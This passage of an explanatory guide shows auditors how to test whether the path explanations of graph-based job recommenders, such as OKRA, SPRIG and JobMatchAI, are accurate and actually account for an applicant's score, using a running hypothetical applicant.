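Xian and colleagues wrote that their explanations "directly reflect how the decisions are generated". This is true of which products become candidates, since only products reached by a walk can appear in the list, but not of their order, which comes from the formula. The agent found an average of 1.4 to 2.0 routes per recommended product, depending on the dataset, so for many products the displayed route was probably the only one. A provider using this method can fairly claim that the agent reached the vacancy by this path, but not that the path explains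 why Ana ranks above someone else.

Designers can also restrict the paths. *Graph Reasoning for Explainable Cold Start Recommendation* (2024) describes PGPR's reward as depending on a handwritten list of permitted path patterns. If a hiring version left out patterns that pass through a postcode, no path through a postcode would appear on the screen. But the lists of numbers from step 1 could still contain information about postcodes, because training uses links from the whole graph.

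Some systems choose which path to display partly for the reader's benefit. In Balloccu and colleagues' 2022 system, the choice depends on how recent the past event in the path is, how well known the connecting node is, and how varied the explanations are across the list. A recruiter might therefore see a famous former employer in the path because recruiters recognise the name.

It can be hard to find out which of these variants a system uses. Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact*, tried to rerun seven published path-finding recommenders and succeeded with three. Of the other four, three came without source code and one needed an outside database that was no longer online. The same study uses "fidelity" to mean the share of recommendations that come with a path. A provider that advertises 100% fidelity in this sense is claiming only that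 every recommendation has an explanation.

### Why an attention weight has no sign

A designer can also join the links with the highest attention weights and display them as a path. These weights were part of the calculation, unlike a path found by a later search. But they don't show whether a link counted for or against the applicant.

The model gives each neighbour a raw number, which may be negative, and then converts these numbers into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Whether a neighbour raises or lowers the score depends on its own numbers and the vacancy's, so the attention weight alone doesn't show it.

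Take an invented applicant with two neighbours and a vacancy whose representation is (3, 4):

| Neighbour | Attention weight | Neighbour's numbers | Dot product with the vacancy | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 0.4 | (2, 1) | 10 | +4 |
| Career break | 0.6 | (1, −2) | −5 | −3 |

The score is 4 − 3 = 1. A display sorted by attention weight would put the career break first, and a recruiter who saw it beside a recommendation would naturally take it as a point in the applicant's favour, although it lowered her score by 3 points. In this tiny model, an auditor can recover the sign by doing the multiplication. Real models pass the average through more layers, which can reverse the sign again. Only tests on the model can show whether a high weight even means a large effect.

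*MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022) tries to solve the sign problem by giving the model two sets of weights, or channels, one for evidence that raises a prediction and one for evidence that lowers it. In one example, the model predicts how well a molecule dissolves in water. Large carbon structures make it dissolve less, while certain oxygen and nitrogen groups make it dissolve more. A single importance value would highlight both in the same way.

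Teufel and colleagues added a second training objective to give the "positive" and "negative" channels opposite meanings, since naming them doesn't do that. The model has to approximate the answer from the channels alone. Cases with below-average answers train the negative channel and cases with above-average answers train the positive one. In a test on 5,000 artificial graphs, where red patterns added to the answer and blue ones subtracted from it, the channels mostly picked out the right patterns.

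In rare cases, evidence leaked faintly into the wrong channel, or the two channels swapped meanings. Teufel and colleagues therefore test every trained model by suppressing one channel at a time. If suppressing the "negative" channel raises the prediction, the name is justified.

### OKRA from the database to the score

OKRA adapts MEGAN's design to hiring, and Schellingerhout and colleagues describe it in enough detail to follow an applicant's data all the way through.

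For each applicant and vacancy, the system builds a small graph by taking random walks of up to 7 links through the full graph and keeping what they reach. The researchers preferred random walks to an exhaustive search because very distant connections add noise. A link that the walks miss can't affect the score or appear in an explanation. A second set of walks could produce a different graph for the same pair, so an auditor needs the stored small graph as well as the database.

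**Turning nodes into numbers.** A language model converts the applicant's self-description and the vacancy text into numbers, but hardware limits mean it processes only the first 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, roughly 70 words of English. In the self-description, these usually cover personal details and the most recent job or education. If Ana mentions bookkeeping further down, that information can reach the model only through the structured part of the database.

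Nodes without much text, such as skills, start with random numbers. The researchers also gave each node a new identifier in every small graph so that the model couldn't memorise items from the test data. If the code works as described, nothing marks the bookkeeping node as bookkeeping, and the model can use only the node's connections. A path that names bookkeeping might then reflect only that the applicant and the vacancy share some skill.

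**Weighting the evidence.** After two layers that mix each node with its neighbours, OKRA has two representations of every node, one from the applicant's side and one from the company's. Four attention networks then assign weights, with one intended for positive reasons and one for negative reasons on each side. But the system multiplies both sides' representations by all four sets of weights, so the architecture doesn't force a "positive, company" weight to raise the company's score. The only training objective Schellingerhout and colleagues report is a ranking loss, which rewards the model for ranking better matches higher. They don't mention an equivalent of MEGAN's extra objective, so the provider of such a system would have to show by experiment that positive weights raise the relevant side's score and negative weights lower it.

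**Adding the applicant and the vacancy again.** The system averages all the nodes in the small graph into 128 numbers for each side. It then adds the applicant's own 128 numbers and the vacancy's own 128, so that averaging doesn't dilute them, which makes 384. Information can reach the score through this step without appearing as a path. By this stage the applicant's numbers may include information from the first 96 tokens of her self-description, from links that aren't displayed and from dead ends. Two thirds of the numbers entering the final layer come from these two nodes, though their share of the score may be different. A path through bookkeeping doesn't show what they contributed.

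**Calculating the score.** One formula turns the applicant-side numbers into a score between −100 and 100, and another does the same for the company side. The final score is their harmonic mean:

final score = 2 × applicant score × company score ÷ (applicant score + company score)

The harmonic mean of 80 and 20 is 3,200 ÷ 100 = 32, whereas an ordinary average would be 50. Schellingerhout and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because a strong score on one side shouldn't make up for a weak one on the other, as when an applicant loves a job for which she is badly underqualified.

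As a result, the same evidence can change the final score a lot or hardly at all. A path that adds 10 points to the side with 20 raises the final score from 32 to about 44, but one that adds 10 points to the side with 80 raises it only to about 33. A company-side path can therefore be accurate about the company's score and still have almost no effect on the ranking.

The formula also gives odd results when the two scores have opposite signs. For 20 and −80 it gives about 53, a better result than for 80 and 20. Schellingerhout and colleagues give no rule for this case. It may never arise in practice, or the code may handle it, but an auditor should test it.

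OKRA ranks well. The results below use nDCG@10, which measures how well the first ten results are ranked and equals 1 when they are in the ideal order. The company recruitment dataset is private, and Zhaopin is a public one from China.

| Model | What it uses | Company data | Zhaopin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | nothing | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Doc2Vec | text | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| TF-IDF (word matching) | text | 0.39 | 0.61 |
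| conSultantBERT (made for recruitment) | text | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Multilingual e5 | text | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| GraphTransformer | graph and text | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| OKRA without its middle layers | graph and text | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| OKRA | graph and text | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Part of the gap between OKRA and the text models on the company data arises because the text models weren't given the database tables. The comparison with the stripped-down OKRA is fairer. Treating the two sides separately and using the four attention networks added a combined 0.09 on one dataset and 0.21 on the other.

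None of these figures measures the explanations. Schellingerhout and colleagues call OKRA "explainable in principle" and say that applicants, employers and recruiters had not yet evaluated its explanations. An OKRA path can support the claim that the model put high weight on these links while scoring one side of the match. To call the links reasons in Ana's favour, an auditor would need to run the suppression test that Teufel and colleagues use.

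### A path generated token by token

A language model can also write the path itself, one node or relation at a time. Hangöbl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SPRIG*, do this for films and music:

1. Sample random routes through the graph and write each one out as a sequence of tokens for users, relations, films and so on.
2. Train a language model to predict the next token, first on general routes and then on routes that lead from a user to a film that user watched.
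3. To make a recommendation, give the model the user and the relation "watched", and let it generate three-link routes. The system keeps 60 partial routes in play and returns up to 50 finished ones.
4. Rank the films by the probability of the route that led to them. If several routes reach the same film, keep only the most probable.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A path of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 would have a probability of 0.18. The system ranks by the logarithm of this probability, which gives the same order as the probability itself, so the score is tied to the displayed path much more closely than in PGPR.

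This rule counts only the best path, so other supporting paths don't raise the score. Ana would score only 0.35, the strength of her postcode path, and the recruiter would see that path.

The probabilities remain unexplained. They depend on everything the model learned in training, including a list of numbers for each user. A hiring version might assign a high probability to the route from Ana through bookkeeping to the vacancy because bookkeeping matters for payroll, or because earlier applicants who resembled her ended up in similar jobs, and the path would look the same in both cases. A language model can also generate a link that isn't in the graph, unless the designers prevent it. A provider can claim at most that this was the most probable of the generated routes to the vacancy, and that its probability set the rank.

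Providers may have a commercial reason to avoid this method. SPRIG reached an nDCG@10 of 0.124 on films and 0.067 on music, while SASRec, an older model that produces no paths, reached 0.126 and 0.189. Hangöbl and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't exact, because SASRec ranks the whole catalogue and SPRIG ranks only the items its paths reach. Xian and colleagues also found that a recommender that only compared lists of numbers slightly outperformed PGPR. A company that cares most about accuracy might reasonably score with such a model and search for paths afterwards.

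### A fixed formula with reported parts

JobMatchAI doesn't need to derive an explanation from a neural network, because its score is a weighted sum of six factors. Vyas and colleagues describe the steps around that sum:

1. Expand the search with related skills from the graph.
2. Collect jobs in three ways: up to 150 by keywords, 150 by similarity of text and 75 through skill links.
3. Merge the three lists. For searches of one or two words the graph counts most, and for longer ones the text does.
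4. Remove jobs whose fixed requirements the person doesn't meet, such as a degree, a certificate or the right visa status.
5. Calculate the six factors and add them up with their weights.
6. Give the six results and the supporting paths to a language model, which writes the explanation.

For step 5, the provider can state exactly how many points each factor contributed, which is the strongest claim any of these procedures allows. That claim doesn't cover the earlier steps. On a small benchmark of New York City government jobs, the first 100 merged results contained 35% of the relevant jobs, compared with 57% for keyword search alone. A job lost in steps 2 to 4 never gets a score, so it has no breakdown to inspect, and the same would be true of an applicant in a system that ranks people.

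A factor's score also depends on more than the path displayed beside it. The skill factor starts from the number of shared skills divided by the number of different skills on both lists combined. If a vacancy asks for four skills, an applicant who lists only two of them gets 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, while one who lists the same two and four unrelated skills gets 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. With a weight of 0.35, the first receives about 0.18 points and the second about 0.09, before any bonus for related skills. Both would see the same two skill paths, even though the second scored lower for listing more skills. The text similarity factor, worth up to 0.10, has no path.

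The written explanation can then leave out information that is clear from the formula. Vyas and colleagues checked 95 explanations from the language model and found no unsupported claims, but only 67 named the factor that had contributed most. The explanations named it for 94% of strong matches and just under 60% of medium and weak ones. The check looked for keywords, so it may have missed some indirect mentions. An auditor can avoid the problem by asking for the six numbers.

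A list of matching features can look like a formula for the score without being one. *Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System Using Semantic Retrieval and Explainable AI* (2026) describes a system that shows which search terms, filters and job details matched, and whether word matching or a neural model mainly supported the result. Even if all the matches are correct, they don't add up to the score, and the system's designers acknowledge that this explanation doesn't fully interpret the model's internal numbers.

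### Questions for the provider

The person answering should be an engineer who can run the system during the conversation, because a sales description such as "graph-based explainable AI" could describe any of the five procedures.

1. **Can you switch off the explanations and still get the same score?** If so, the path probably comes from a later search, or is a description of weights or factors that the model had already calculated. If there is no score without a path, the system walks or generates its paths.
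2. **Which number do you sort by?** It could be the similarity of two lists of numbers, the probability of a path, a weighted sum, or a combination of two scores as in OKRA. Ask to see this number for Ana and for Ben.
3. **When several paths reach the same vacancy, does the score depend on which one you show?** In PGPR it doesn't. In SPRIG the best path sets the score, and in Ana's recommender all three add up.
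4. **How do you choose the path for the screen?** The rule may favour short paths, rare skills, recent events or familiar names, and it may exclude whole types of path. Ask for the list of permitted types.
5. **Can a displayed weight be negative?** If not, it can't separate reasons for an applicant from reasons against her. If the system has "positive" and "negative" weights, ask what trained them to differ and what happened when the engineers suppressed each set.
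6. **What enters the last step of the calculation besides the displayed path?** Ask in particular about the applicant's own representation, free text and links that lead nowhere, and how much of a CV the model reads.
7. **What happens before scoring?** A keyword search or a fixed requirement may have removed people who have no score and no path.
8. **Does any step use random numbers?** Ask the engineer to run Ana's application twice from the beginning. If her score or path changes, the provider needs to have stored the random settings or the small graph from the original run.
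9. **Does a language model write the final sentence?** If so, ask for the exact information it received, and compare the sentence with that.

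## Check the path against the records

Once an auditor knows how a system makes its paths, they have to check whether the paths are true. The path on Ana's screen has two links: she has bookkeeping skills, and the vacancy requires them. For each link, the auditor has to check whether it is in the graph, whether it matches the CV or the vacancy, and whether it was true on the day of the decision. A program can do the first check for every path the system has stored, but the other two usually require a person with the documents.

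One wrong link makes the whole path false, so longer paths are more likely to be false. If each link has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a two-link path is right about 90% of the time (0.95²) and a four-link path about 81% (0.95⁴).

### Links that are not in the graph

A program that searches a graph for paths can return only links that the graph contains. A language model that writes a path token by token can invent them. Balloccu and colleagues measured how often this happens in their paper on PEARLM, a film and music recommender, which they first released in 2023 and revised in 2024. They call their measure the path faithfulness rate:

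PFR@k = generated paths whose first *k* links are all in the graph ÷ all generated paths

They applied it to Path Language Modeling (PLM), an earlier recommender that also writes its own paths:

| Dataset | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| LastFM (music) | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Only 6% of the three-link film paths consisted entirely of real links. If every link had the same 58% success rate as the first, independently of the others, about 20% of the paths would have been entirely real (0.58³), so PLM did worse as its paths got longer. PLM's developers had not released their code, so Balloccu and colleagues had to rebuild the system, and the original may have performed somewhat differently.

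A false link can be impossible, such as one that lists a viewer as an actor, or believable, such as one that puts Johnny Depp in *Interstellar*. The equivalents in hiring would be "Ana requires bookkeeping" and "Ana has skill SAP" when she has never used SAP's business software. A recruiter would notice the first immediately but would have to look up the second.

PEARLM prevents both kinds with constrained decoding, which permits only links present in the graph. At each step, the language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the decoder rules out the tokens that the graph doesn't allow at that point. After "Ana, has skill", it can choose only from the skills that the graph links to Ana. Adding this constraint to PLM raised its three-link rate to 1 on both datasets. Hangöbl and colleagues also say that constrained decoding guarantees valid links. All these results concern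 films and music, so they don't show how often an unconstrained hiring system would invent a link.

The auditor can calculate the same rate for a hiring system by checking all its stored paths against the graph as it stood on the decision date. Using today's graph could make a correct path look false if someone has since deleted a link.

The program should also test whether the links join up and end at the vacancy. *X-KGRank* (Rajpurohit and Patel, 2026) describes a film recommender that ranks films first and looks for paths afterwards. For a user who wanted a mind-bending thriller, it suggested *What Lies Beneath*, which fits, and *Twister*, a disaster film about tornadoes. Both came with the same path, which ran from the user through *Girl, Interrupted* to another viewer and, as printed, didn't reach either recommended film.

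### Readers rarely notice false paths

Balloccu and colleagues also surveyed 164 people to see whether they could spot the errors. Each participant received an invented viewing history and rated explanations for film recommendations. The researchers warned only one of the two groups that explanations might contain mistakes.

| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an error in a false path | 33.3% | 13.3% |
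| Reported an error in a true path | 10.7% | 22.0% |

Overall, 23.3% detected the inaccuracies. The warning seems to have made people more suspicious but not more accurate, since the warned group reported errors in true paths more often than in false ones. An on-screen warning that explanations may contain mistakes is therefore unlikely to help employers much.

On a scale from 1 to 3, the unwarned group rated false paths higher for transparency than a simple "because you watched this film" (2.00 compared with 1.66), but trusted them less (1.51 compared with 1.67). In the warned group, the two types tied on transparency. The comparison between true and false paths is less reliable because the researchers wrote the true ones by hand while PLM generated the false ones, so participants may have reacted partly to the writing. Recruiters with a CV in front of them might do better than these film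 viewers if they look at it.

### Where each link came from

To compare a link with a document, the auditor needs to know which document to open. A link's provenance is the record of where it came from and how the system derived it. *Towards Explainable Automated Knowledge Engineering with Human-in-the-loop*, by Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, reports interviews with 13 experts on building knowledge graphs. The experts considered provenance tracking critical, but their practices were incomplete and not standardised. An auditor may well receive a graph whose links have no recorded source.

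The right provenance record depends on how the link got into the graph:

| Kind of link | Example | What can go wrong | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Ana ticked "bookkeeping" on the application form | Wrong box, old entry, another person's file | Form or database row, who entered it, date |
| Extracted from text | A parser found "bookkeeping" in Ana's CV | Misread word, lost context | Exact passage, parser version, confidence |
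| Inferred by rule | Ana was a payroll clerk, which an occupation classification relates to payroll accountant | Wrong occupation code, or a rule that doesn't fit this person | Job title as written, code, rule, version of the classification |
| Added for a shared attribute | Ana has the same postcode as a past hire | Coincidence, old address, mistaken identity | Both people's data with dates, and the rule that joined them |

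**Recorded links** are the easiest to check, but a database row shows only that somebody entered the information. If Ana exaggerated on both the form and her CV, the two would match. A certificate, a reference or a short bookkeeping test could reveal the exaggeration.

Links extracted from a CV often lose their context. The 2024 system *HRGraph* instructs a language model to list education, skills, experience and "any other helpful token" from a CV, separated by commas. In such a list, "accounting" could stand for a degree, a few months of work or a department the person sold software to. In the paper's case study, the system recommended an accountant's job to someone who works mainly in sales because of the "accounting" entry. The paper presents this as an example of a nuanced explanation, but an auditor would want to read the sentence in the CV that contained the word.

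Accuracy also varies within a CV. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) reports that, in tests on artificial CVs, a system using Claude 4 was right for 96% of dates, 96% of names and 83% of long text. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but errors in long text matter because it includes descriptions of past jobs, where applicants often mention their skills.

Parsers misread vacancies too. *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026) reports on a competition to match sentences, mostly from job advertisements, to the 13,939 skills in ESCO, the EU classification. One mid-ranking entry matched "microsoft-dynamics", a family of business software, to computational fluid dynamics. The entry placed a clearly irrelevant skill among its top five for 15% of the sentences, compared with 4% for the winner. A payroll vacancy could easily mention Microsoft Dynamics, and the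 same error would then add a requirement to the graph that the employer never set.

An ESCO label can also look correct but be wrong. "Guide staff" sounds like general management, but its official description limits it to teams that deal with the rules on grants. ESCO also lists "appraise sizable goods" as another name for "assess seizable goods", apparently a typing error. Veys and colleagues reviewed 30 pairs of ESCO names that had few words in common and found that about 10% of the pairs differed in meaning. They deliberately chose unusual pairs, so the rate for ESCO as a whole is probably lower. Still, the auditor should compare the CV with the skill's description, not just its label.

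**Inferred links** depend on both a rule and the facts fed into it. In *JobHop v2*, Johary, Bied and colleagues (2026) turned about 400,000 CVs from the Flemish public employment service into career histories with ESCO occupation codes. They proceeded as follows:

1. A language model copies the job title exactly as written and separately suggests a standard title.
2. A classifier proposes an occupation code based on the original title and the job description. The system accepts the code if the classifier's confidence is above 0.45.
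3. If not, the classifier tries the suggested standard title, and this time its confidence must be above 0.85.
4. If that fails too, the occupation stays "unknown", as it did for 6.9% of nearly two million jobs.

Keeping the original title lets an auditor see what the system changed. The "unknown" label is just as useful, since a system without one has to assign a code even when the match is weak. The 0.45 threshold may suit research on careers, but it seems too low for rejecting an applicant. If the confidence figure is a true probability, a code accepted at 0.46 is more likely wrong than right.

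A rule can also make one fact look like two. Suppose Ana's recommender assumes that everyone who has been a payroll clerk can do bookkeeping, and her CV doesn't mention bookkeeping. Both paths on her screen would then come from the same line of her CV, which would earn her 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. The recruiter would see two reasons and could tell only from the provenance records that both came from that line.

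JobMatchAI expands a search for Go, a programming language, to include distributed systems and microservices. Many people who write Go have probably worked on neither, so an explanation should describe these skills as related to Go, not as skills the applicant has.

A link based on a shared attribute, such as the postcode Ana shares with the past hire, can be true without showing anything about the applicant's ability. To verify the link, the auditor needs both addresses and their dates, because the past hire may have moved since getting the job.

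X-KGRank shows how a system can rely on weak links. It looks for a direct path between the user and the film, then for a shared genre, and then for a link between films that the same people rated. If it finds none of these, it inserts a placeholder link to give the language model something to write about. An auditor should ask whether a hiring system has a similar fallback, and whether the recruiter can tell when the system has used it.

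### What was true on the decision date

Each link needs at least two dates, one for when the fact was true and one for when the system added the link. Suppose the employer shortlisted Ana on 3 June and the system added a bookkeeping certificate to her record on 10 June. The link may be correct, but it can't have contributed to the 3 June score.

The word "present" in a CV often causes trouble. If Ana's CV from March 2024 lists her as a payroll clerk "2021–present", a system reading it in 2026 could treat the job as current. In *JobHop v2*, the language model replaces "present" with the date the employment service captured the CV. This avoids assuming that the job continued, but a reader might wrongly conclude that Ana left in March 2024. The auditor therefore needs both the original wording and the capture date.

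Johary and colleagues also look for dates in the future, jobs that end before they start and jobs that last more than 40 years. An auditor could run these checks on a whole graph in minutes. But the researchers' cleaning can also remove real information, such as a short break between jobs, because it merges consecutive jobs with the same title and employer if the gap between them is three months or less.

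Vacancies change as well. An employer might add bookkeeping to the requirements after the first applications arrive, and later applicants would be scored against a different list. The auditor should check each score against the version of the vacancy in force when the system calculated it.

### How many links to check

The auditor can't compare millions of links with CVs by hand, so they have to take a random sample. If 5% of the links were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Sixty correct links are therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. The auditor should draw a separate sample for each kind of link, because 60 correct form entries are no evidence that the CV parser is accurate.

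This sample can't reveal missing links. To find those, the auditor has to start with the CVs of rejected applicants, mark the required skills they mention, and check whether the graph contains them. Vyas and colleagues found that skills missed by JobMatchAI's parser were the main limit on its search quality. In a system that ranks applicants, such a gap could keep a qualified person from getting an interview without appearing in any displayed path.

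### The sentence written from the path

Many recruiters will see only a sentence based on the links, not the links themselves. JobMatchAI finishes the scoring before its language model writes the explanation, and the model receives only the factor scores and the supporting paths, without the CV or the full vacancy.

The ranking is final before the language model starts, so a persuasive sentence can't raise a candidate's score. Vyas and colleagues write that the model "can explain a ranking but cannot hallucinate a high one". The separation also makes it harder for the model to present an irrelevant detail from the CV, such as a hobby, as a reason.

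The model's explanation of a correct score can still be misleading. One sample explanation in the JobMatchAI paper refers to the user's "verified expertise in Python and React". In this system, a skill match is "verified" if the graph links both the candidate and the job to the skill. Nobody has tested the candidate's Python, though a recruiter would assume somebody had.

X-KGRank also keeps its language models out of the ranking, but they still wrote false sentences. One described *Twister* as a mind-bending thriller with unexpected plot twists, repeating the user's search. Another, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave the film *52 Pick-Up* the wrong director and invented part of its cast. Qwen still had the highest average quality score of the three models tested, 0.97 out of 1, because the score was based on features such as length, sentence structure and mentioning the title, and did not test accuracy.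 These were small models, and the comparison had only 16 cases, so today's systems may make far fewer such errors. A provider that reports a high "explanation quality" score should still have to say what the score measures.

Vyas and colleagues call JobMatchAI's explanations "auditable and traceable", but they tested only part of this claim. They checked the wording of 95 explanations against the scores and found no unsupported claims. When a factor scored below 0.5, the explanation mentioned the weakness in 86 of 91 cases. The check didn't trace explanations back to the CVs, so if the parser had misread a CV, a sentence repeating the mistake would have passed. In a user study, 20 students, job seekers and employed professionals rated the explanations 4.17 out of 5 for helpfulness, but none of them had to audit one. The design should make an audit much easier, especially of the arithmetic,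 but no outsider has yet shown that an explanation can be traced all the way back to the CV.

An auditor can check a sentence by splitting it into separate claims. Suppose Ana's screen shows this sentence: "Ana is a strong match because of her proven bookkeeping expertise and current payroll work."

- **"Strong match"** agrees with her score of 0.90.
- **"Proven" and "expertise"** have no support, since the graph contains only "has skill bookkeeping".
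- **"Current"** depends on the end date of her job as a payroll clerk.
- **"Because of"** is a claim about how the system calculated the score, and neither the CV nor the vacancy can confirm it.

A safer sentence would be "Ana's CV lists bookkeeping, which the vacancy requires." A fixed template can produce it without a language model, as long as the link between Ana and bookkeeping came from her CV.

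### True paths that do not affect the score

In the PEARLM experiments, making the paths true did not make the recommendations better. Without constrained decoding, only 6% of PLM's three-link film paths were true, and its recommendations scored 0.27 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality. With constrained decoding, all the paths were true and the score was still 0.27. PEARLM itself scored 0.44 with the constraint and 0.45 without it. The paths may have influenced individual recommendations, but these results are a reason not to infer too much from a path being true.

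An explanation can also be true but give a reason that doesn't apply to the person. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, tested G-Refer, a system that retrieves facts from a graph for a language model to write up. In its explanations of book recommendations, an average of 11% of the features mentioned were false, but 46% had no support in the reader's known preferences. Wang and Liu call both problems failures of "faithfulness", although neither figure measures whether a feature affected the ranking. The 46% is an estimate, because the test inferred readers' preferences from their past reviews.

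Suppose the provider releases a version that gives Ana's bookkeeping path a strength of 0 and her postcode path 0.65. Ana still scores 0.90, and her screen still shows bookkeeping. Her CV lists the skill and the vacancy requires it, so the path passes every check against the records, even though it no longer adds to her score.

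## Test whether the path accounts for the score

In that version, bookkeeping adds nothing to Ana's score, yet the provider could still call the path on her screen faithful. Research on recommenders gives the word three meanings:

- **The path exists in the graph.** Balloccu and colleagues' path faithfulness rate measures this.
- **The path fits the person's history.** It resembles the paths that led to the person's earlier choices.
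- **The path reports what produced the score.** An auditor who wants to know why Ana scored 0.90 needs this meaning, because the other two have nothing to do with cause.

### Why a good fit with history is not enough

Zhu, Xian and colleagues (2021), in *Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning*, define faithfulness partly as reflecting the model's reasoning and partly as consistency with the person's past behaviour. Their measure covers only the consistency. They applied it to LOGER, a shopping recommender that learns which general patterns, or rules, connect customers to products:

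1. For each of 50 customers, sample about 1,000 paths to products the customer is already linked to.
2. Work out what share of these paths follows each rule.
3. Do the same for 20 paths that the system offers as explanations.
4. Compare the two sets of shares, *P* and *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × sum of *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ × sum of *Q* log(*Q*/*M*), where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*

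The result is 0 if the shares are identical and about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if they have no rule in common. LOGER scored 0.47 for mobile phones and 0.34 for groceries, compared with 0.56 and 0.42 for PGPR, the path-walking agent. Twenty people ranked the explanations by how well they fit a customer's history, and on average they also preferred LOGER's.

Suppose half the paths between Ana and the jobs she has applied for run through a skill and half through an earlier job. Her screen shows one path of each kind, so the divergence is 0, the best possible result, and it would be 0 even if the postcode accounted for most of her score.

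### Remove the shown paths, then keep only them

To investigate what caused the score, the auditor has to change the model's input and recalculate the score. The auditor removes the shown paths in the necessity test and keeps only those paths in the sufficiency test.

necessity drop = full score − score without the shown paths

sufficiency gap = full score − score with only the shown paths

Papers usually call these Fid+ and Fid−, where "Fid" is short for fidelity. With this sign convention, a good explanation has a large drop and a small gap. In the original version of Ana's recommender, the tests give these results:

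| Removed from Ana's graph | Score left | Drop | Reaches 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 0.60 | 0.30 | no |
| Earlier job | 0.65 | 0.25 | no |
| Postcode (keeps only the shown paths) | 0.55 | 0.35 | no |
| Bookkeeping and earlier job (both shown paths) | 0.35 | 0.55 | no |
| Bookkeeping and postcode | 0.25 | 0.65 | no |
| Earlier job and postcode | 0.30 | 0.60 | no |

Removing both shown paths cuts Ana's score from 0.90 to 0.35, so she needed them to make the shortlist. Keeping only those two paths leaves her with 0.55, which is below the threshold that Ben also missed. The two paths were therefore not sufficient, and something the recruiter couldn't see must have contributed to her score.

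The auditor should record the change in points as well as the decision. Ana would lose her place if any single path were removed, so the decisions alone make the three paths look equally important. The points show that the hidden path contributed most.

Providers' figures may follow other conventions. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) allows either accuracy or predicted probability as the measure. If removing a path lowers the probability of a correct match from 0.99 to 0.60, the prediction may still be correct, in which case the drop is 0 in accuracy but 0.39 in probability. *RAW-Explainer* (Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah, 2025) ignores the sign of the change, so a removal that improves a result counts the same as one that worsens it. The "faithfulness" score in *GInX-Eval* (2023) comes from a sufficiency test alone.

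Other papers combine the two tests into one score. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. For Ana this would be 2 × 0.55 × 0.65 ÷ (0.55 + 0.65), or about 0.60. This figure does not show that her explanation passed one test and failed the other, so an auditor should ask for both numbers.

Both tests concern the model, not the job. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) points out that an explanation can match a model's predictions very well without identifying the true causes of the outcome.

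### When either of two paths is enough

Suppose another recommender scores applicants by their single strongest path, as SPRIG does. Carla has a bookkeeping certificate and has worked as a bookkeeper, and each fact gives her a path that scores 0.80. The threshold is again 0.70, and her screen shows only the certificate.

| Paths left | Carla's score |
|---|---|
| Certificate and job | 0.80 |
| Job only | 0.80 |
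| Certificate only | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0 |

The sufficiency test distinguishes a redundant reason from an irrelevant one, which the necessity test alone cannot do. Removing Carla's certificate doesn't change her score, so the necessity drop is 0. But she still scores 0.80 with only the certificate, so the path is sufficient. In the altered version of Ana's recommender, removing bookkeeping also changes nothing, but keeping only bookkeeping gives her a score of 0.

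*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) observes that faithful explanations highlight all possible causes of a prediction. It measures faithfulness as the harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency, which is 0 if either is 0. Carla's one-path explanation is sufficient but has a necessity of 0, so its faithfulness would be 0. That seems harsh for an explanation that is true, but the recruiter should at least know that there is another sufficient reason for the score.

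To find such pairs, the auditor has to remove paths together. Ten paths have 1,024 possible combinations, and a computer can usually try them all. When there are more paths, it makes sense to test them one at a time, then in pairs, then in groups that depend on similar facts, such as all the paths related to bookkeeping.

### Deleting a link or silencing it

Ana's bookkeeping path has two links, one between Ana and bookkeeping and one between bookkeeping and the vacancy. Cutting the first is usually better, because cutting the second would affect all 100 applicants. If several of Ana's paths share the first link, cutting it removes them all, and the result applies to those paths as a group.

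There are also two ways to cut a link in a graph neural network. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes between deleting the link and silencing it, which leaves the link in place but sets the information it carries to zero. Suppose a model averages the contributions of an applicant's three neighbours: bookkeeping (9), a payroll job (6) and a short course (3), giving 6.

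- Deleting the course gives (9 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7.5, so the course appears to have lowered the score.
- Silencing it gives (9 + 6 + 0) ÷ 3 = 5, so the course appears to have raised it.

Both calculations are correct. Deletion shows what would have happened if the applicant had never listed the course, which is close to what a rejected applicant would want to know. Silencing shows how much the course contributed to the actual calculation.

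Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if a model adds up neighbours' contributions with fixed weights, as Ana's recommender does with its paths. For models that use averages or attention, they ranked the links by importance using each method, then scored both rankings with both methods. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, each ranking scored better under the method that had produced it. None of the data came from hiring, but a provider that chooses the removal method could choose the more flattering one. The auditor should run both and report any disagreement.

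### Graphs unlike any in the training data

The sufficiency test leaves Ana's graph with one skill and one earlier job, but no address, education or other employers. A neural network trained on full records may have had no training examples like this. If it gives her a low score, the score may be low because the missing evidence mattered, or because the network handles nearly empty records badly.

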